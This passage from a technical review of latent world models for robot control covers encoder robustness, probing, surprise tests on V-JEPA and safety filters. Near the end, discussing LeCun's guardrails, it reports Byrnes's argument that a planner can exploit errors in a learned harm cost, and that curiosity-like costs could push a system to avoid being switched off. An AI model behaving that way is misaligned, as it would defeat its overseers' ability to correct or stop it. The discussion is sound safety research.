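AdaJEPA gained more on the familiar T block than on either new shape, so a large part of the error it corrects does not come from distribution shift. Across 14 test settings, the error memory's average gain was 84 per cent of AdaJEPA's. None of the methods helped with the red block, whose angle the encoder no longer records properly.

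Which layers need updating can also hint at why a model failed. Wang and colleagues found that on new shapes, adaptation worked about as well with the encoder frozen, which suggests that the predictor needed correcting. Freezing the encoder made adaptation less effective with altered images and new maze layouts. In new mazes, the default updates raised success from 53 to 66 per cent, and updating the predictor's first layer instead of its last raised it to 79 per cent.

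In tests by Lee and colleagues, adaptation added only 0.01 to 0.03 seconds to each round of planning. When they ran 50 episodes together with separate weights for each, a round took 8.3 seconds, compared with 6.7 without adaptation. A more serious limit is that the model learns from a mistake only after the robot has made it, which would be too late to protect the vase.

### Invariant encoders and wider data

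Training can also teach the encoder to ignore a disturbance. An and colleagues added noise to LeWorldModel's training images and recovered much of the success lost to noise, though the best amount of added noise varied by task. On Reacher, success with clean images also rose, from 59 per cent to between 76 and 82, so the gain there was not only in robustness.

The designer has to know what an encoder can safely ignore. Wang and colleagues suspect that their model uses colour to tell the movable block from the anchor, since both are T-shaped. An encoder that ignored colour could confuse the two. An and colleagues take a sounder rule from the theory of bisimulation, which treats two pictures as the same state only if every action has the same consequences in both. Applying this rule requires knowing those consequences, so it still requires varied actions.

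Training on more shapes also helps. With the same total of 16,000 training episodes, AdaJEPA succeeded on 51.9 per cent of trials with new shapes when the episodes covered four shapes, and on 45.8 per cent when they covered one. Adaptation can partly replace training data. After training on 1,000 episodes with one shape, adaptation raised success on familiar shapes from 28.1 to 60.8 per cent, while a frozen model trained on 16,000 episodes reached 43.5 per cent.

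### Dynamics or correlations

If a model fails when the background turns red, its predictions, or at least its planning, depend on something that doesn't affect motion. The model may still have learned how blocks move. Even a correct predictor will start from the wrong latent state if the encoder misrepresents a red block. Recovery after a few small updates to the last layers suggests that much of what the model learned about motion remains usable, although the success of the fixed-weight remedies weakens this evidence.

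Changing the physics tests a model's dynamics more directly, but far fewer such tests exist. stable-worldmodel can change friction and mass, but its published Push-T results include no separate test of either. Wang and colleagues reduced the agent's mass to a fifth in one maze test. In another, they raised damping twentyfold, which slows the agent much as friction would. With planning by gradient descent, the frozen model's success rate fell from 82.7 to 77.3 per cent in both tests, a smaller difference than the variation between test sets. The researchers suggest that the model might infer the new dynamics from the three recent frames it sees, but frequent replanning could also hide wrong predictions. Comparing predicted and real motion step by step would distinguish these explanations.

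Even a model with the right causal structure cannot detect from one picture that a floor has become slippery. A fair test has to include some movement in the model's input first, then check whether its predictions change. Recolouring also does not reveal the kind of confounding in the icy-road logs.

All these experiments took place in simulators, with changes that researchers chose in advance. A real robot may face evening light, a worn gripper and a new floor at the same time. Most models had also trained on narrow data, often with one set of colours, so a model trained on varied video of real scenes may not be as brittle. Engineers could measure predictive consistency on a real robot, because it needs only recorded frames and actions. But scoring many plans from exactly the same moment requires a simulator, and without one it is much harder to tell whether the predictor or the planner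 caused a failure.

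## What probes and surprise tests show about understanding

Success rates measure how well a planner performs with a model. Researchers have also tried to find out more directly what information a latent state contains and whether the network uses that information. They read known quantities from the state, measure prediction error on physically impossible events, and edit the state to see what changes.

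### Linear probes

A linear probe estimates a known quantity $y$, such as the horizontal position of a block, from the latent state:

$$\hat y=w\cdot z+b$$

The researcher freezes the encoder, uses it to encode frames for which a simulator supplies the true $y$, chooses $w$ and $b$ to minimise the squared error, and tests the result on other frames. A nonlinear probe replaces the formula with a small network. It can find quantities that the encoder stores along a curve, but it also does more of the computation itself, so its success is weaker evidence of how the latent state is organised.

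Maes and colleagues probed LeWorldModel and the frozen encoder that DINO-WM uses. The table gives the correlation between estimated and true values, where 1 is perfect.

| Quantity | LeWorldModel, linear | LeWorldModel, nonlinear | DINO-WM, linear | DINO-WM, nonlinear |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two-Room: agent position | 0.996 | 1.000 | 0.824 | 0.999 |
| Push-T: block position | 0.986 | 0.999 | 0.997 | 0.999 |
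| Push-T: block angle | 0.902 | 0.990 | 0.979 | 0.995 |
| Cube: cube position | 0.997 | 0.999 | 0.991 | 0.998 |
| Cube: gripper rotation | 0.124 | 0.213 | 0.828 | 0.917 |
| Cube: cube rotation | 0.062 | 0.164 | 0.176 | 0.304 |
| Cube: joint velocity | 0.095 | 0.386 | 0.763 | 0.852 |

Probes easily recover positions from LeWorldModel's representations, but they recover almost no information about rotations in the three-dimensional task. A plain cube looks the same after a quarter turn, which may partly explain the low score for cube rotation. The gripper's rotation is visible, however, and DINO-WM's encoder captures it.

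A low velocity score for one latent state isn't necessarily a defect in LeWorldModel, since a single frame doesn't show speed and the model's predictor compares several. DINO-WM's higher score probably comes from a correlation in the recordings. A script controlled the arm, so some poses usually go with fast movement, and a probe can estimate speed from the pose alone.

### What a probe score leaves open

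A linear probe can score highly on a network that has learned nothing. In *Is a Linear Probe Evidence of a Linear Representation?*, Kutluozen, Internò and Klindt (2026) fed two variables through a fixed random transformation into an untrained network. Once the network was about 100 units wide, a linear probe recovered both variables almost perfectly, because a weighted sum of enough random functions can approximate nearly any smooth function.

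The same thing happens to a lesser degree in image encoders. On drawings of people and animals, a probe of DINOv3, a successor to DINO-WM's encoder, explained 88 per cent of the variance in the objects' positions. A probe of an untrained copy explained 33 per cent, or 66 per cent with better tuning. LeWorldModel's probe results include no untrained network for comparison, so they don't show how much of each score comes from training.

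Kutluozen and colleagues recommend also running the regression backwards, from the true variables to the latent state, as Klindt and colleagues did for the Reacher arm. Positions explained 18 per cent of the variance in DINOv3's features, compared with 2 per cent in the untrained copy. The forward score rose from 0.855 in the smallest DINOv3 model they tested to 0.914 in the largest, while the backward score fell from 0.257 to 0.169. This fits Terver and colleagues' finding that a larger encoder can make the distance to a goal less informative.

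A backward score also has an upper limit. If SIGReg works as intended, all 192 directions of LeWorldModel's latent state have equal variance. The five variables of Push-T (two positions with two coordinates each, and one angle) can then linearly explain at most $5/192$ of the total variance, or 2.6 per cent. The remaining variance may come from nonlinear functions of the same five variables or from irrelevant detail, and a nearly perfect probe score is compatible with either. All of it counts towards the planner's distance to the goal.

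A probe can score low even when the latent state contains the information it is looking for. *Stop Probing, Start Coding* (Barin-Pacela, Joshi and colleagues, 2026) considers networks that pack more features into a vector than it has dimensions. Suppose a latent state has two numbers. An open door adds $(1, 0)$ to it, a lit lamp adds $(0, 1)$, and a broken vase adds $(-1.2, 0.8)$. If no recording shows an open door together with a broken vase, a probe that outputs "open" whenever the first number exceeds 0.5 is right on every recording. When both occur, the first number is $-0.2$ and the probe outputs "shut". The eight possible combinations all produce different vectors, so a nonlinear probe could tell them apart, but no linear probe can correctly identify whether the door is open in all eight.

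A probe's accuracy also depends on the choice of labels. In 2022, Kenneth Li and colleagues probed a network trained to predict legal moves in the board game Othello. Linear probes for whether a square was black, white or empty reached at most 79 per cent accuracy. Later work instead labelled each piece by whether it belonged to the player about to move or to the opponent. With those labels, *How High Is 0.6?* (2026) reports 99 per cent accuracy.

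Even a perfect probe cannot show that the rest of the system uses the information it recovers. *The Evaluation Protocol Determines the Result* (2026) reproduced LeWorldModel on Two-Room. Linear probes again recovered the agent's position almost perfectly, and recovered the action from two successive latent states with an $R^2$ of 0.93. The agent still failed to converge on its goal, so the fault was outside the encoder, as Maes and colleagues had suspected.

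More decodable detail can even accompany worse planning. When Maes and colleagues added an image-reconstruction loss to LeWorldModel's training, success on Push-T fell from 96 to 86 per cent, though the second figure varied by several points between runs. *Beyond Linear Decodability* (2026) found that robot models that take written instructions succeeded more often on instructions whose target object was easier to decode, but the paper notes that this association does not establish a cause.

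### Surprise at impossible events

Developmental psychologists cannot ask a baby whether a ball still exists behind a screen. They show the baby a possible event and an impossible one, and treat longer looking at the impossible one as a sign that it violated an expectation. Garrido, Ballas and colleagues (2025), in *Intuitive physics understanding emerges from self-supervised pretraining on natural videos*, applied this method to V-JEPA. The model receives the first frames of a clip and predicts the encodings of the following ones. "Surprise" is the average distance between those predictions and the encodings of the real frames:

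$$S=\frac1N\sum_{k=1}^{N}\lVert\hat z_{t+k}-\mathrm{enc}(o_{t+k})\rVert_1$$

The model passes a pair of videos if $S$ is higher for the impossible one. The test requires no labels or further training, and random guessing would pass 50 per cent of pairs on average.

V-JEPA averaged 98 per cent on IntPhys, a set of simple computer-generated scenes, and 66 and 62 per cent on two other benchmarks, GRASP and InfLevel. Untrained copies scored close to chance on most properties, as did VideoMAEv2, which predicts pixels, and two models that handle both text and video, Qwen2-VL and Gemini 1.5 Pro. Those last two had to state which video was impossible, while the others had to produce a larger error on it. They are also old by 2026 standards, so their scores are weak evidence about current language models.

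V-JEPA did well on tests of whether objects persist, move continuously and keep their shape. A smaller version did not do significantly better than untrained networks on solidity, collisions or constant colour. Garrido and colleagues suggest that it did poorly on collisions because they are rare in the training videos and the model's frame rate is too low to follow them. The amount of training video mattered less than its content. A model trained on only 128 hours of instructional videos stayed above 70 per cent accuracy on every property the researchers considered, while one trained on videos of short hand movements scored close to chance.

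### IntPhys 2

*IntPhys 2* (Bordes, Garrido and colleagues, 2025) is a harder test, with realistic scenes, moving cameras and objects that stay hidden for longer. Each scene has four videos. In one scene, for example, the first video shows a ball rolling down a path, hitting a brick and changing direction, and the second shows it passing straight through the brick. The other two videos show the same trajectories without the brick, so the change of direction is now impossible and the straight path is possible. A model whose prediction error is always higher for one trajectory, with or without the brick, gets exactly half of the comparisons between possible and impossible videos right.

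| | IntPhys | IntPhys 2, main set | IntPhys 2, held-out set |
|---|---|---|---|
| V-JEPA | 98.3 | 53.8 | 54.7 |
| V-JEPA 2 | 87.2 | 57.5 | 56.4 |
| Cosmos-4B | 85.4 | 49.4 | 48.8 |
| VideoMAEv2 | 59.4 | 53.8 | 53.5 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 56.4 | 55.6 | 56.1 |
| People | | 96.4 | 92.4 |

The figures are percentages correct, and most of the models' scores on the main set are the best of several settings. On the held-out set, V-JEPA 2 got 97 of 172 pairs right, where guessing would average 86. If the pairs were independent, guessing would do at least that well about one time in twenty. The IntPhys column also weakens the case that JEPA training is special, because Cosmos scored almost as high as V-JEPA 2 and predicts in the latent space of an autoencoder, which learns by reconstruction.

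*When Does Latent Prediction Error Support Physical Surprise Claims* suggests that V-JEPA 2's encoder contains little more information about physical possibility than its prediction error reveals. Hristov, Slavov and Vasilev (2026) trained linear classifiers on frozen features to separate possible from impossible IntPhys 2 videos. On unseen scenes, the classifiers were 57.9 per cent accurate with V-JEPA 2's features and 49.2 per cent with VideoMAE2's. Similar classifiers using V-JEPA 2's features identified changes to a video's colours or brightness 97.7 per cent of the time. Physical possibility is therefore not easy to read from the features, though they might contain it in a more complicated form that a linear classifier would miss.

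### What the prediction error responds to

The strongest evidence against interpreting prediction error as physical surprise comes from a test with a simulated falling ball. Hristov and colleagues placed either a solid platform or an opening beneath the ball. In each setting, the ball either stopped at the platform's height or kept falling.

| | Ball stops | Ball keeps falling |
|---|---|---|
| Solid platform | Possible | Impossible |
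| Opening | Impossible | Possible |

V-JEPA 2's average error was higher when the ball stopped than when it kept falling, both over the opening and over the platform. This looks like an understanding of support over the opening, where the ball should fall, but the opposite over the platform, where it should stop. A simpler explanation for both results is that a sudden stop is harder to predict than a continued fall. A single error threshold for calling a video impossible flagged about 69 per cent of the possible videos, including every one in which the ball landed normally on the platform.

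A higher error on one impossible event is therefore weak evidence unless researchers have also tested the same motion in a setting where it is possible. This problem doesn't explain V-JEPA's 98 per cent on IntPhys, which uses the same crossed design of four videos per scene.

In *Probing Where Surprise Happens*, Xu and Cai (2026) checked whether the extra error appears where the impossible event occurs. They marked the patches of each video that showed the violation and compared the error there with the error over the whole video. For one V-JEPA model, early in its training on videos from cameras worn by infants, the two measures disagreed on 43 of 150 pairs. In 19 of those, the whole-video error correctly identified the impossible video, but the error at the violation did not.

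That model was poor by either measure, at 66 and 71 correct pairs out of 150. Larger models did better. When Xu and Cai counted only the relevant patches, accuracy on continuous motion rose from about 68 to 73 per cent for a V-JEPA trained on two million videos, but fell from about 80 to 54 per cent for a small model trained on another set of infant videos. Much of the small model's original score on this property therefore came from irrelevant patches, unlike the larger model's.

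Maes and colleagues gave LeWorldModel a simpler test, in which an object either changed colour or jumped to a random position halfway through an episode. The jump raised the model's prediction error significantly in all three environments, while the colour change had a weaker, non-significant effect. In Two-Room and Push-T, PLDM's error rose significantly after either change.

The jump is easy to detect, even for a model that always predicts no change. If an object normally moves 1 cm per step, the model's error is 1 cm, and when the object jumps 30 cm, the error rises to 30 cm. The model passes the test without representing motion, let alone solidity. An agent that moves through a wall at its usual speed would be a better test, because it would move no farther than in an ordinary step.

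Hristov and colleagues found signs that LeWorldModel's errors depend on both dynamics and appearance. Giving the predictor a wrong action while holding the observed frames fixed raised the error, so the model uses actions. But changing the colours also raised the error, even though the simulated physics stayed the same.

### Editing plans inside Sokoban agents

A researcher can test whether a network uses the information a probe reads by changing that information inside the network and watching how its behaviour changes. The clearest examples come from Sokoban, a puzzle in which a player pushes boxes onto targets in a small maze. The player cannot pull a box, so one wrong push can make a level unsolvable.

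In 2019, Guez and colleagues trained a recurrent network on Sokoban from rewards alone, with no search procedure and no loss for predicting the next state. Its internal state was a grid with a vector for each square, and it updated this grid several times before each move. It solved more levels when it was allowed extra updates before its first move, as one would expect from a planner.

Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024), in *Planning in a Recurrent Neural Network that Plays Sokoban*, reproduced this result and noticed that the agent sometimes walks in circles in difficult positions, which gives it more updates before it pushes a box. They also trained linear probes to predict the agent's later moves from its internal state. When they altered the state along the directions the probes had found, the agent's moves changed accordingly.

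In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) decoded whole plans from the agent's internal state. For each square, one probe predicted the direction from which the agent would next step onto it, and another predicted the direction in which a box would next leave it. Together, these predictions formed a map of the intended route, and the map became more accurate with each internal update. In levels with a short and a long route, the researchers wrote the long route into the internal state, and the agent often followed it.

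These edits show that the decoded plan helps to cause the agent's behaviour, which a probe score cannot establish. They also show that a network can develop something like planning without being given an explicit model, but not that it contains a separate predictor that could be extracted and used for another task. The network's plans are also unusually easy to find, because Sokoban is fully visible and deterministic and the network's grid matches the board square by square.

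The result suggests that MuZero's policy network may do some lookahead internally, which could explain why Hamrick and colleagues found that the network alone kept most of the full system's performance. In *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024) found evidence of such lookahead in the network of Leela Chess Zero, an open-source program modelled on AlphaZero. In selected positions, disturbing the network's internal values on the square of a future move changed its choice of current move far more than disturbing the values on most other squares.

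There appears to be no comparable published test of the latent rollouts that MuZero or a JEPA planner searches through. The decoded pictures of MuZero's latent states only read them. The method would carry over easily, though. If a probe with weights $w$ reads the angle of a block, the smallest edit that changes its reading by $\Delta$ is

$$z'=z+\frac{\Delta}{\lVert w\rVert^2}\,w$$

A researcher could make this edit, run the predictor with a push, and compare the result with a rollout from a real frame in which the block has the new angle. If the two agree, the predictor uses the angle. If they don't, the result is harder to interpret, because the encoder may also store the angle in other directions, or it might not produce the edited state from any picture. For Othello, Kenneth Li and colleagues edited a network's representation of the board rather than a plan. After they changed a piece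 in that representation, the network's predicted moves mostly followed the altered board.

### Accurate orbits without the law of gravity

A model can predict very well and still not contain the law that a physicist would use. Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, trained a transformer on the positions of planets in simulated solar systems. It learned to predict the planets' paths accurately. Newton's law gives the force behind those paths as

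$$F=\frac{Gm_1m_2}{r^2}$$

where $m_1$ and $m_2$ are the two masses, $r$ is the distance between them and $G$ is a constant. The researchers then trained the model further on a small number of examples of the force and asked it for the force in other cases. A program that searches for formulas found strange expressions in its answers, and a different one for each sample of solar systems. None was Newton's.

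A planet that follows an ellipse returns to the same points, so a network can predict its path without calculating any force, much as Kepler described orbits before Newton explained them. Vafa and colleagues conclude that the model relied on rules of thumb specific to its task.

The model was not a JEPA, and its poor results after a little extra training may mean only that it stored the law in a form that is hard to reuse. But the warning also applies to latent world models. The identifiability theorems concern the variables an encoder recovers, and a model with the right variables can still combine them by a rule that works only for the kinds of motion in its recordings.

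### The dispute over "understanding"

Garrido and colleagues say that V-JEPA has acquired an understanding of intuitive physics. Their best argument is that the same standard should apply to infants and models. Psychologists infer that infants know objects persist from how long they look at impossible events, and V-JEPA passes tests of the same form after learning only from unlabelled video. On IntPhys's private test set, it equalled or beat human volunteers on every property. A test of this understanding shouldn't require Newton's law, since people can catch a ball without being able to write down an equation. The objection that the model has only learned a statistical regularity is weak, because the continued existence of objects behind screens is a regularity that children may also learn from experience.

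The best reply is to accept all this and ask how widely the regularity applies. Someone who knows that solid objects block each other can use that knowledge in an unfamiliar scene, even when the camera is moving, and whether the ball stops or keeps going. People score 96 per cent on IntPhys 2, and V-JEPA 2 scores 57.5. Its errors on the falling ball depended on the motion and not on the platform. On this view, a concept differs from a narrow regularity because it still works when the surroundings change and can be used for purposes it was not learned for.

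The reply is convincing against the general claim. The evidence supports a narrower claim, that V-JEPA has learned that objects persist and move continuously in simple scenes and over short periods. Defenders can still object that IntPhys 2 tests memory as much as physics. Its videos last about ten seconds, while V-JEPA processes clips of three or four, so the model may lose track of a hidden ball even if it has learned that balls persist. Running the same scenes with the ball hidden for one second, two seconds or longer would help separate the two explanations.

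## What safe control requires of a latent model

A latent model that is good enough for a system to deliver a parcel may not be good enough to stop it from breaking a vase on the way. To avoid such harm, the latent state must represent the hazard, and the model's predictions must be accurate for dangerous actions, including those missing from the recorded data. The system must also detect where those predictions are unreliable, and its planner must not be able to exploit the remaining errors. Finally, someone has to specify what counts as harm.

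### Whether the latent state contains the hazard

MuZero's training does not push it to encode a vase that doesn't affect the reward, and adding a safety rule afterwards does not help. If a clear path and a path with a vase in it have the same latent state, a rule based only on that state must allow both or forbid both.

If the vase never varies in the recordings, a JEPA's training objective does not reward encoding it. If the vase stands somewhere different in each recording but never moves within one, its position is a slow feature, which SIGReg or a variance penalty favours. Other ways of preventing collapse may not favour it.

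*Measuring the Conservatism of Latent Safety Filters for World Models* (Mootz, Amani and Akhavian, 2026) tests a case of this kind. A planner pushes a ball through a maze containing a randomly placed block. The block appears in the camera images, while other sensors supply the ball's position and speed. The world model is a JEPA that uses inverse dynamics to prevent collapse. Mootz and colleagues made 600 pairs of scenes that differed only in where the block stood, so that the same push caused a collision in one scene but not the other. In a typical pair, the distance between the two latent states was about 0.001 per cent of the distance between those of unrelated scenes. The encoder had discarded the information about the block, probably because the other sensors already supplied data on the ball's motion.

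They then built three safety filters, which check each proposed action and brake if it looks dangerous. All three used labels marking which actions led to a collision, and each was set to accept about 2 per cent of dangerous actions.

| Where the labels enter | Scene pairs told apart | Block collisions accepted | Safe actions refused | Goals reached |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A classifier on the finished world model | 0% | 15% | 30% | 39% |
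| The world model's own training as well | 10% | 12% | 32% | 32% |
| A separate encoder trained only on the labels | 86% | 3% | 16% | 72% |

Without a filter, the planner also reached 72 per cent of the goals, but 37 per cent of all episodes ended against a wall and 11 per cent against the block. The separate encoder cut these figures to 6 and 1 per cent. It learned to represent the block because the labels depended on it, so nothing in its training would have led it to represent a vase that nobody had labelled. The results come from one maze and one world model.

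Sometimes the camera cannot see the hazard. *How Well Do Latent World Models Understand Partially Observable Safety Constraints?* (Kim, Nakamura and Bajcsy, 2025) describes an experiment in which a robot arm held a pan of wax over a hotplate and had to lift it before the wax passed 72°C. With a colour camera and an infrared camera, the filter lifted the pan in all 20 trials. With the colour camera alone, it failed to lift the pan in 17. A linear probe on the colour images identified overheating with 87 per cent accuracy, but most of the frames were safe. When safe and unsafe frames counted equally, its accuracy was 63 per cent, compared with 50 per cent for guessing.

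Kim and colleagues then trained a model that received only colour images but had to reconstruct the infrared ones too. Its filter lifted the pan in all 20 trials, though at widely varying temperatures and often earlier than necessary. The extra training apparently helped the model predict that lifting the pan prevents overheating, but the training could not add temperature information that the colour images lack.

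### Finding one variable in a rotated code

A latent state can contain every true variable without showing which direction corresponds to the hazard. In the best case described by Klindt and colleagues, the latent state is a rotation or reflection of the true variables. This preserves the distance to a goal, but a limit on a single true variable can become a limit on a combination of latent coordinates.

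Suppose $s_1$ is how far a gripper is to the right and $s_2$ is how far forward it is. A vase stands on the right, so the gripper must keep $s_1\le1$. The encoder rotates these coordinates by 45 degrees, and an engineer mistakenly applies the limit to the first latent number, $z_1$.

| True position $(s_1,s_2)$ | Latent state $(z_1,z_2)$ | Really allowed? | Allowed by $z_1\le1$? |
|---|---|---|---|
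| (1.2, 0) | (0.85, 0.85) | No | Yes |
| (0, 1.2) | (−0.85, 0.85) | Yes | Yes |
| (0.9, −0.9) | (1.27, 0) | Yes | No |

The positions in the top two rows are equally far from the origin, so a cost function that is unchanged by rotation assigns them the same value, although only one of them endangers the vase. The correct limit is $0.71z_1+0.71z_2\le1$. In general, $s_1=q\cdot z$ for some direction $q$, but $q$ cannot be determined from unlabelled recordings, because every rotation of the code satisfies the training objective equally well.

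Labelled examples can determine $q$. If the encoder recovered the variables exactly up to a rotation, $N$ suitable states with known values of $s_1$ would be enough for a latent state of $N$ numbers. Real encoders also distort the variables nonlinearly, so researchers usually train a classifier on many labelled images. Those images need to include cases that break the usual correlations.

### States from which failure is unavoidable

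Recognising a broken vase is not enough, because a fast robot may be unable to stop before it hits one. Hamilton–Jacobi reachability, a method from control theory, finds the situations in which it is already too late. Let $\ell(s)$ be a safety margin that is negative when a failure has occurred. The method computes

$$V(s)=\min\Big\{\ell(s),\ \max_a V(s')\Big\}$$

where $s'$ is the state that follows action $a$. $V$ is the smallest margin that the system will ever have if it does its best from now on. If $V$ is negative, failure is unavoidable. An ordinary value adds up rewards, so a quick delivery can make up for a broken vase, but a minimum does not allow that trade.

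For example, a robot is heading for the vase at a speed of 4 squares per step, with 5 free squares between them. At each step it can reduce its speed by at most 1 before it moves. If it brakes as hard as it can, this happens:

| Step | Speed | Free squares left |
|---|---|---|
| Start | 4 | 5 |
| 1 | 3 | 2 |
| 2 | 2 | 0 |
| 3 | 1 | −1 |

The vase is still whole at the start, but $V=-1$. With 6 free squares, the robot would stop right beside the vase and $V$ would be 0. To find every state from which failure is unavoidable, a program works backwards. It marks the failures, then marks every state in which all actions lead to a marked state, and repeats the second step until it finds no more.

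A safety filter predicts the state that would follow each proposed action. If $V$ at that state is above a small threshold, the filter allows the action. Otherwise it replaces the action with the one whose predicted state has the highest $V$. The proposals can come from any planner, or from a person steering the robot.

*Generalizing Safety Beyond Collision-Avoidance via Latent-Space Reachability Analysis* (Nakamura, Peters and Bajcsy, 2025) applied the method to latent states. A classifier trained on labelled images supplies $\ell$, and the world model predicts the next latent state. There are too many latent states to check one by one, so a network learns to approximate $V$ through reinforcement learning on the world model's rollouts.

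They first tested it on a simulated car that had to avoid a round obstacle, a problem for which they could also compute the exact answer. From 250 starting states in which a collision was avoidable, the filter that used images kept the car safe in 240. A similar filter that received the true state did so in 246. When they removed right turns from the training data, the filter wrongly classified states as unsafe if only a right turn could save the car. That error is cautious, but gaps in the data can also make a filter overconfident.

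A real robot arm had to pick up an open bag of Skittles without spilling any. A policy trained on bad demonstrations spilled sweets in 11 of 15 attempts. With the filter it spilled in 4, and in 3 of those it lost a single sweet. The filter still worked with bags of other colours and a black tablecloth, but it failed to prevent spills with two kinds of M&M's, whose bags are stiffer. Nakamura and colleagues suggest that the frozen encoder represented the new bags as similar but the predictor had learned only how a Skittles bag moves. The model had also needed 150 recordings of spills, because a filter can avoid only outcomes that its world model can predict.

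### Comparison with constrained reinforcement learning

Constrained reinforcement learning instead has an agent maximise reward while keeping the expected number or probability of violations below a limit. Nakamura and colleagues compared their filter with one such method, SQRL, which learns to estimate the risk that an action will eventually cause a violation and blocks actions whose risk exceeds a chosen threshold. Both methods used the same latent states and failure classifier. The simulated task was to lift a block from between two others without toppling them, and the policy to be filtered was a Dreamer agent whose reward already included a penalty for toppling.

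| Method | Lifted safely | Toppled a block | Did not finish |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dreamer with a penalty | 64% | 36% | 0% |
| SQRL, risk limit 0.1 | 68% | 28% | 4% |
| SQRL, risk limit 0.05 | 8% | 22% | 70% |
| Reachability filter | 80% | 20% | 0% |

With 50 trials per method, the filter's 10 failures are not clearly different from SQRL's 14 at the looser limit. The more convincing difference is that SQRL nearly stopped working when its risk limit was halved, although the filter's threshold also had to be chosen. Neither method is close to safe, since the better one still toppled a block in a fifth of the trials. The comparison covers one constrained method on one task, so it is weak evidence about constrained reinforcement learning in general.

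### Errors about actions nobody took

The formula for $V$ contains a maximum over actions, so computing $V$ requires a search, which can exploit the model's errors. If the model wrongly predicts that an unusual movement avoids a failure, $V$ is too high and the filter may recommend that movement. *Uncertainty-aware Latent Safety Filters for Avoiding Out-of-Distribution Failures* (Seo, Nakamura and Bajcsy, 2025) gives an example with a simulated car. The model's training data had no recordings of the car entering a certain danger zone, and when a rollout took the car there, the model predicted that it would reappear somewhere safe.

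Their remedy, UNISafe, trains several networks to predict the next latent state and measures how much they disagree:

$$u=H(\text{average of the predictions})-\text{average of }H(\text{each prediction})$$

Here $H$ measures how spread out a probability distribution is. Suppose every network predicts a 50% chance that a push opens the door. The average prediction is as spread out as each separate one, so $u=0$, and the uncertainty is due to chance. If half the networks instead give the door a 100% chance of opening and the other half give it 0%, the average is still 50%, but each separate prediction has no spread. Then $u=\log 2\approx0.69$, which suggests that the networks lack data.

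UNISafe treats any step with $u$ above a threshold as a failure and computes $V$ as before, so the filter also avoids states that would force the robot into unfamiliar ones. In simulation, an arm had to pull the middle block out of a stack of three. Each row in the table covers 1,000 starting positions.

| Filter | Succeeded safely | Failed | Did not finish | Actions overridden |
|---|---|---|---|---|
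| None | 58% | 41% | 1% | 0% |
| Reachability only | 68% | 30% | 1% | 7% |
| UNISafe | 72% | 20% | 8% | 38% |
| UNISafe, counting chance as uncertainty | 54% | 18% | 28% | 51% |

UNISafe halved the failures but intervened about five times as often as the plain filter. The filter in the bottom row avoids both disagreement and chance and often leaves the task unfinished, which is why it matters to separate the two. On a real robot arm, Seo and colleagues replayed 50 action sequences that had collapsed a Jenga tower, and UNISafe prevented more of the collapses than the plain filter did.

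Checking for disagreement can still miss errors that all the networks share. Seo and colleagues also note that a familiar situation does not guarantee a correct prediction. They set the threshold using recordings held out from training. This bounds how often the filter mistakenly flags familiar behaviour, but not how often it misses an unfamiliar danger, because they had no examples of such dangers to calibrate on.

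### What a calibrated filter guarantees

Conformal calibration can guarantee a limit on the chance that a filter misses a dangerous action, if enough dangerous actions have been recorded. Mootz and colleagues scored 598 recorded dangerous actions and set the threshold at the 11th lowest score. A new dangerous action from the same distribution then has at most an 11 in 599 chance, just under 2 per cent, of scoring below the threshold and getting through. The limit holds even if the latent state is poor.

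The guarantee holds only on average over all dangers. The filter that could not detect the block met the 2 per cent target overall, yet accepted 15 per cent of the collisions that the block caused. If broken vases made up 1 per cent of recorded dangers, a filter could let the robot break every vase and still meet the target. The guarantee also assumes that future actions resemble the calibration actions, which were random. A planner chooses its actions by searching, so the 2 per cent figure may not hold for them.

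A calibrated filter also blocks more safe actions when it has less information. In another experiment by Kim and colleagues, a robot tilted an opaque bottle that was either empty or full of rice. They calibrated one filter that used only a camera and another that also used a touch sensor, allowing each to miss about 12 per cent of spills. With a full bottle, each filter let the robot spill in 7 of 50 trials. With an empty bottle, where pouring is harmless, the filter with touch allowed pouring in 30 of 50 trials and the camera-only filter in 9.

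Mootz and colleagues measure this effect by grouping similar combinations of latent state and action into cells. If a filter must allow or block each cell as a whole, then to block every recorded danger it must also block every safe action that shares a cell with one. It would block about 96 per cent of safe actions with the original world model and 45 per cent with the separate encoder.

Refusing an action also helps only if the action taken instead is safe. Braking works for a ball in a maze, but if a robot stops moving while a pan of wax is on a hotplate, the wax overheats.

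### LeCun's guardrails and the objection to them

LeCun proposes to build safety into the planner's objectives. LeCun (2023) calls the design "Objective-Driven AI". Its hard-wired costs would include guardrails that penalise harm. In its simplest form, the planner minimises

$$C_{\text{task}}+\sum_i\lambda_i G_i$$

where each $G_i$ measures one kind of harm and $\lambda_i$ is its weight. The attraction is that a designer could add or change a guardrail without retraining the whole system, and that the planner would take it into account in every plan.

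The weights matter because other terms in the sum can outweigh a penalty. In the parcel example, the short route was worth 5.9 and the detour 3.9, so the planner still takes the short route and breaks the vase if the penalty lowers that route's value by less than 2. A filter based on reachability avoids this trade-off, but it needs the same measure of harm.

Steven Byrnes, an AI alignment researcher, objects that nobody knows how to write or learn those measures for the harms that matter most. A designer might ask people to rate videos for how kindly a robot behaves, train a network to predict the ratings, and freeze it as a guardrail. The planner would then search for plans that the network rates highly. Some plans unlike anything in the videos would score well only because the network's predictions about them are wrong. The critic that predicts future costs has the same weakness. Byrnes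 adds that other costs LeCun suggests, such as curiosity, could work against human control, since a system can pursue almost any goal better if nobody switches it off.

A reply, *H-JEPA might be technically alignable in a modified form*, suggests changes to the architecture to address these points. It concedes that the design is not provably safe, but says the same of other mainstream approaches, including training language models on human feedback. The comparison is fair, but it doesn't supply the missing cost terms. LeCun has argued elsewhere that intelligence does not by itself create a drive to dominate. This doesn't answer the objection either, because a planner without that drive can still break a vase if its cost terms don't account for the vase.

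The robot experiments support both sides to some extent. People can label a spilled bag of sweets in a picture, and labels for 1,300 recordings were enough to learn a useful cost function. Even for harms this simple, the filter became more reliable once it also avoided unfamiliar states. Byrnes's objection is strongest for harms that people cannot recognise in an image or that appear only years later. No experiment described here tests a guardrail against such harms.

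### Guaranteed Safe AI

The Guaranteed Safe AI proposal (Dalrymple and colleagues, 2024) would require a proof rather than a good test record. It has three parts: a world model that describes mathematically how the AI system affects its surroundings, a specification of which effects are acceptable, and a verifier that produces a checkable proof that the system meets the specification according to the model. The proof is only as reliable as the world model, so people need to be able to examine the model and judge whether it is accurate.

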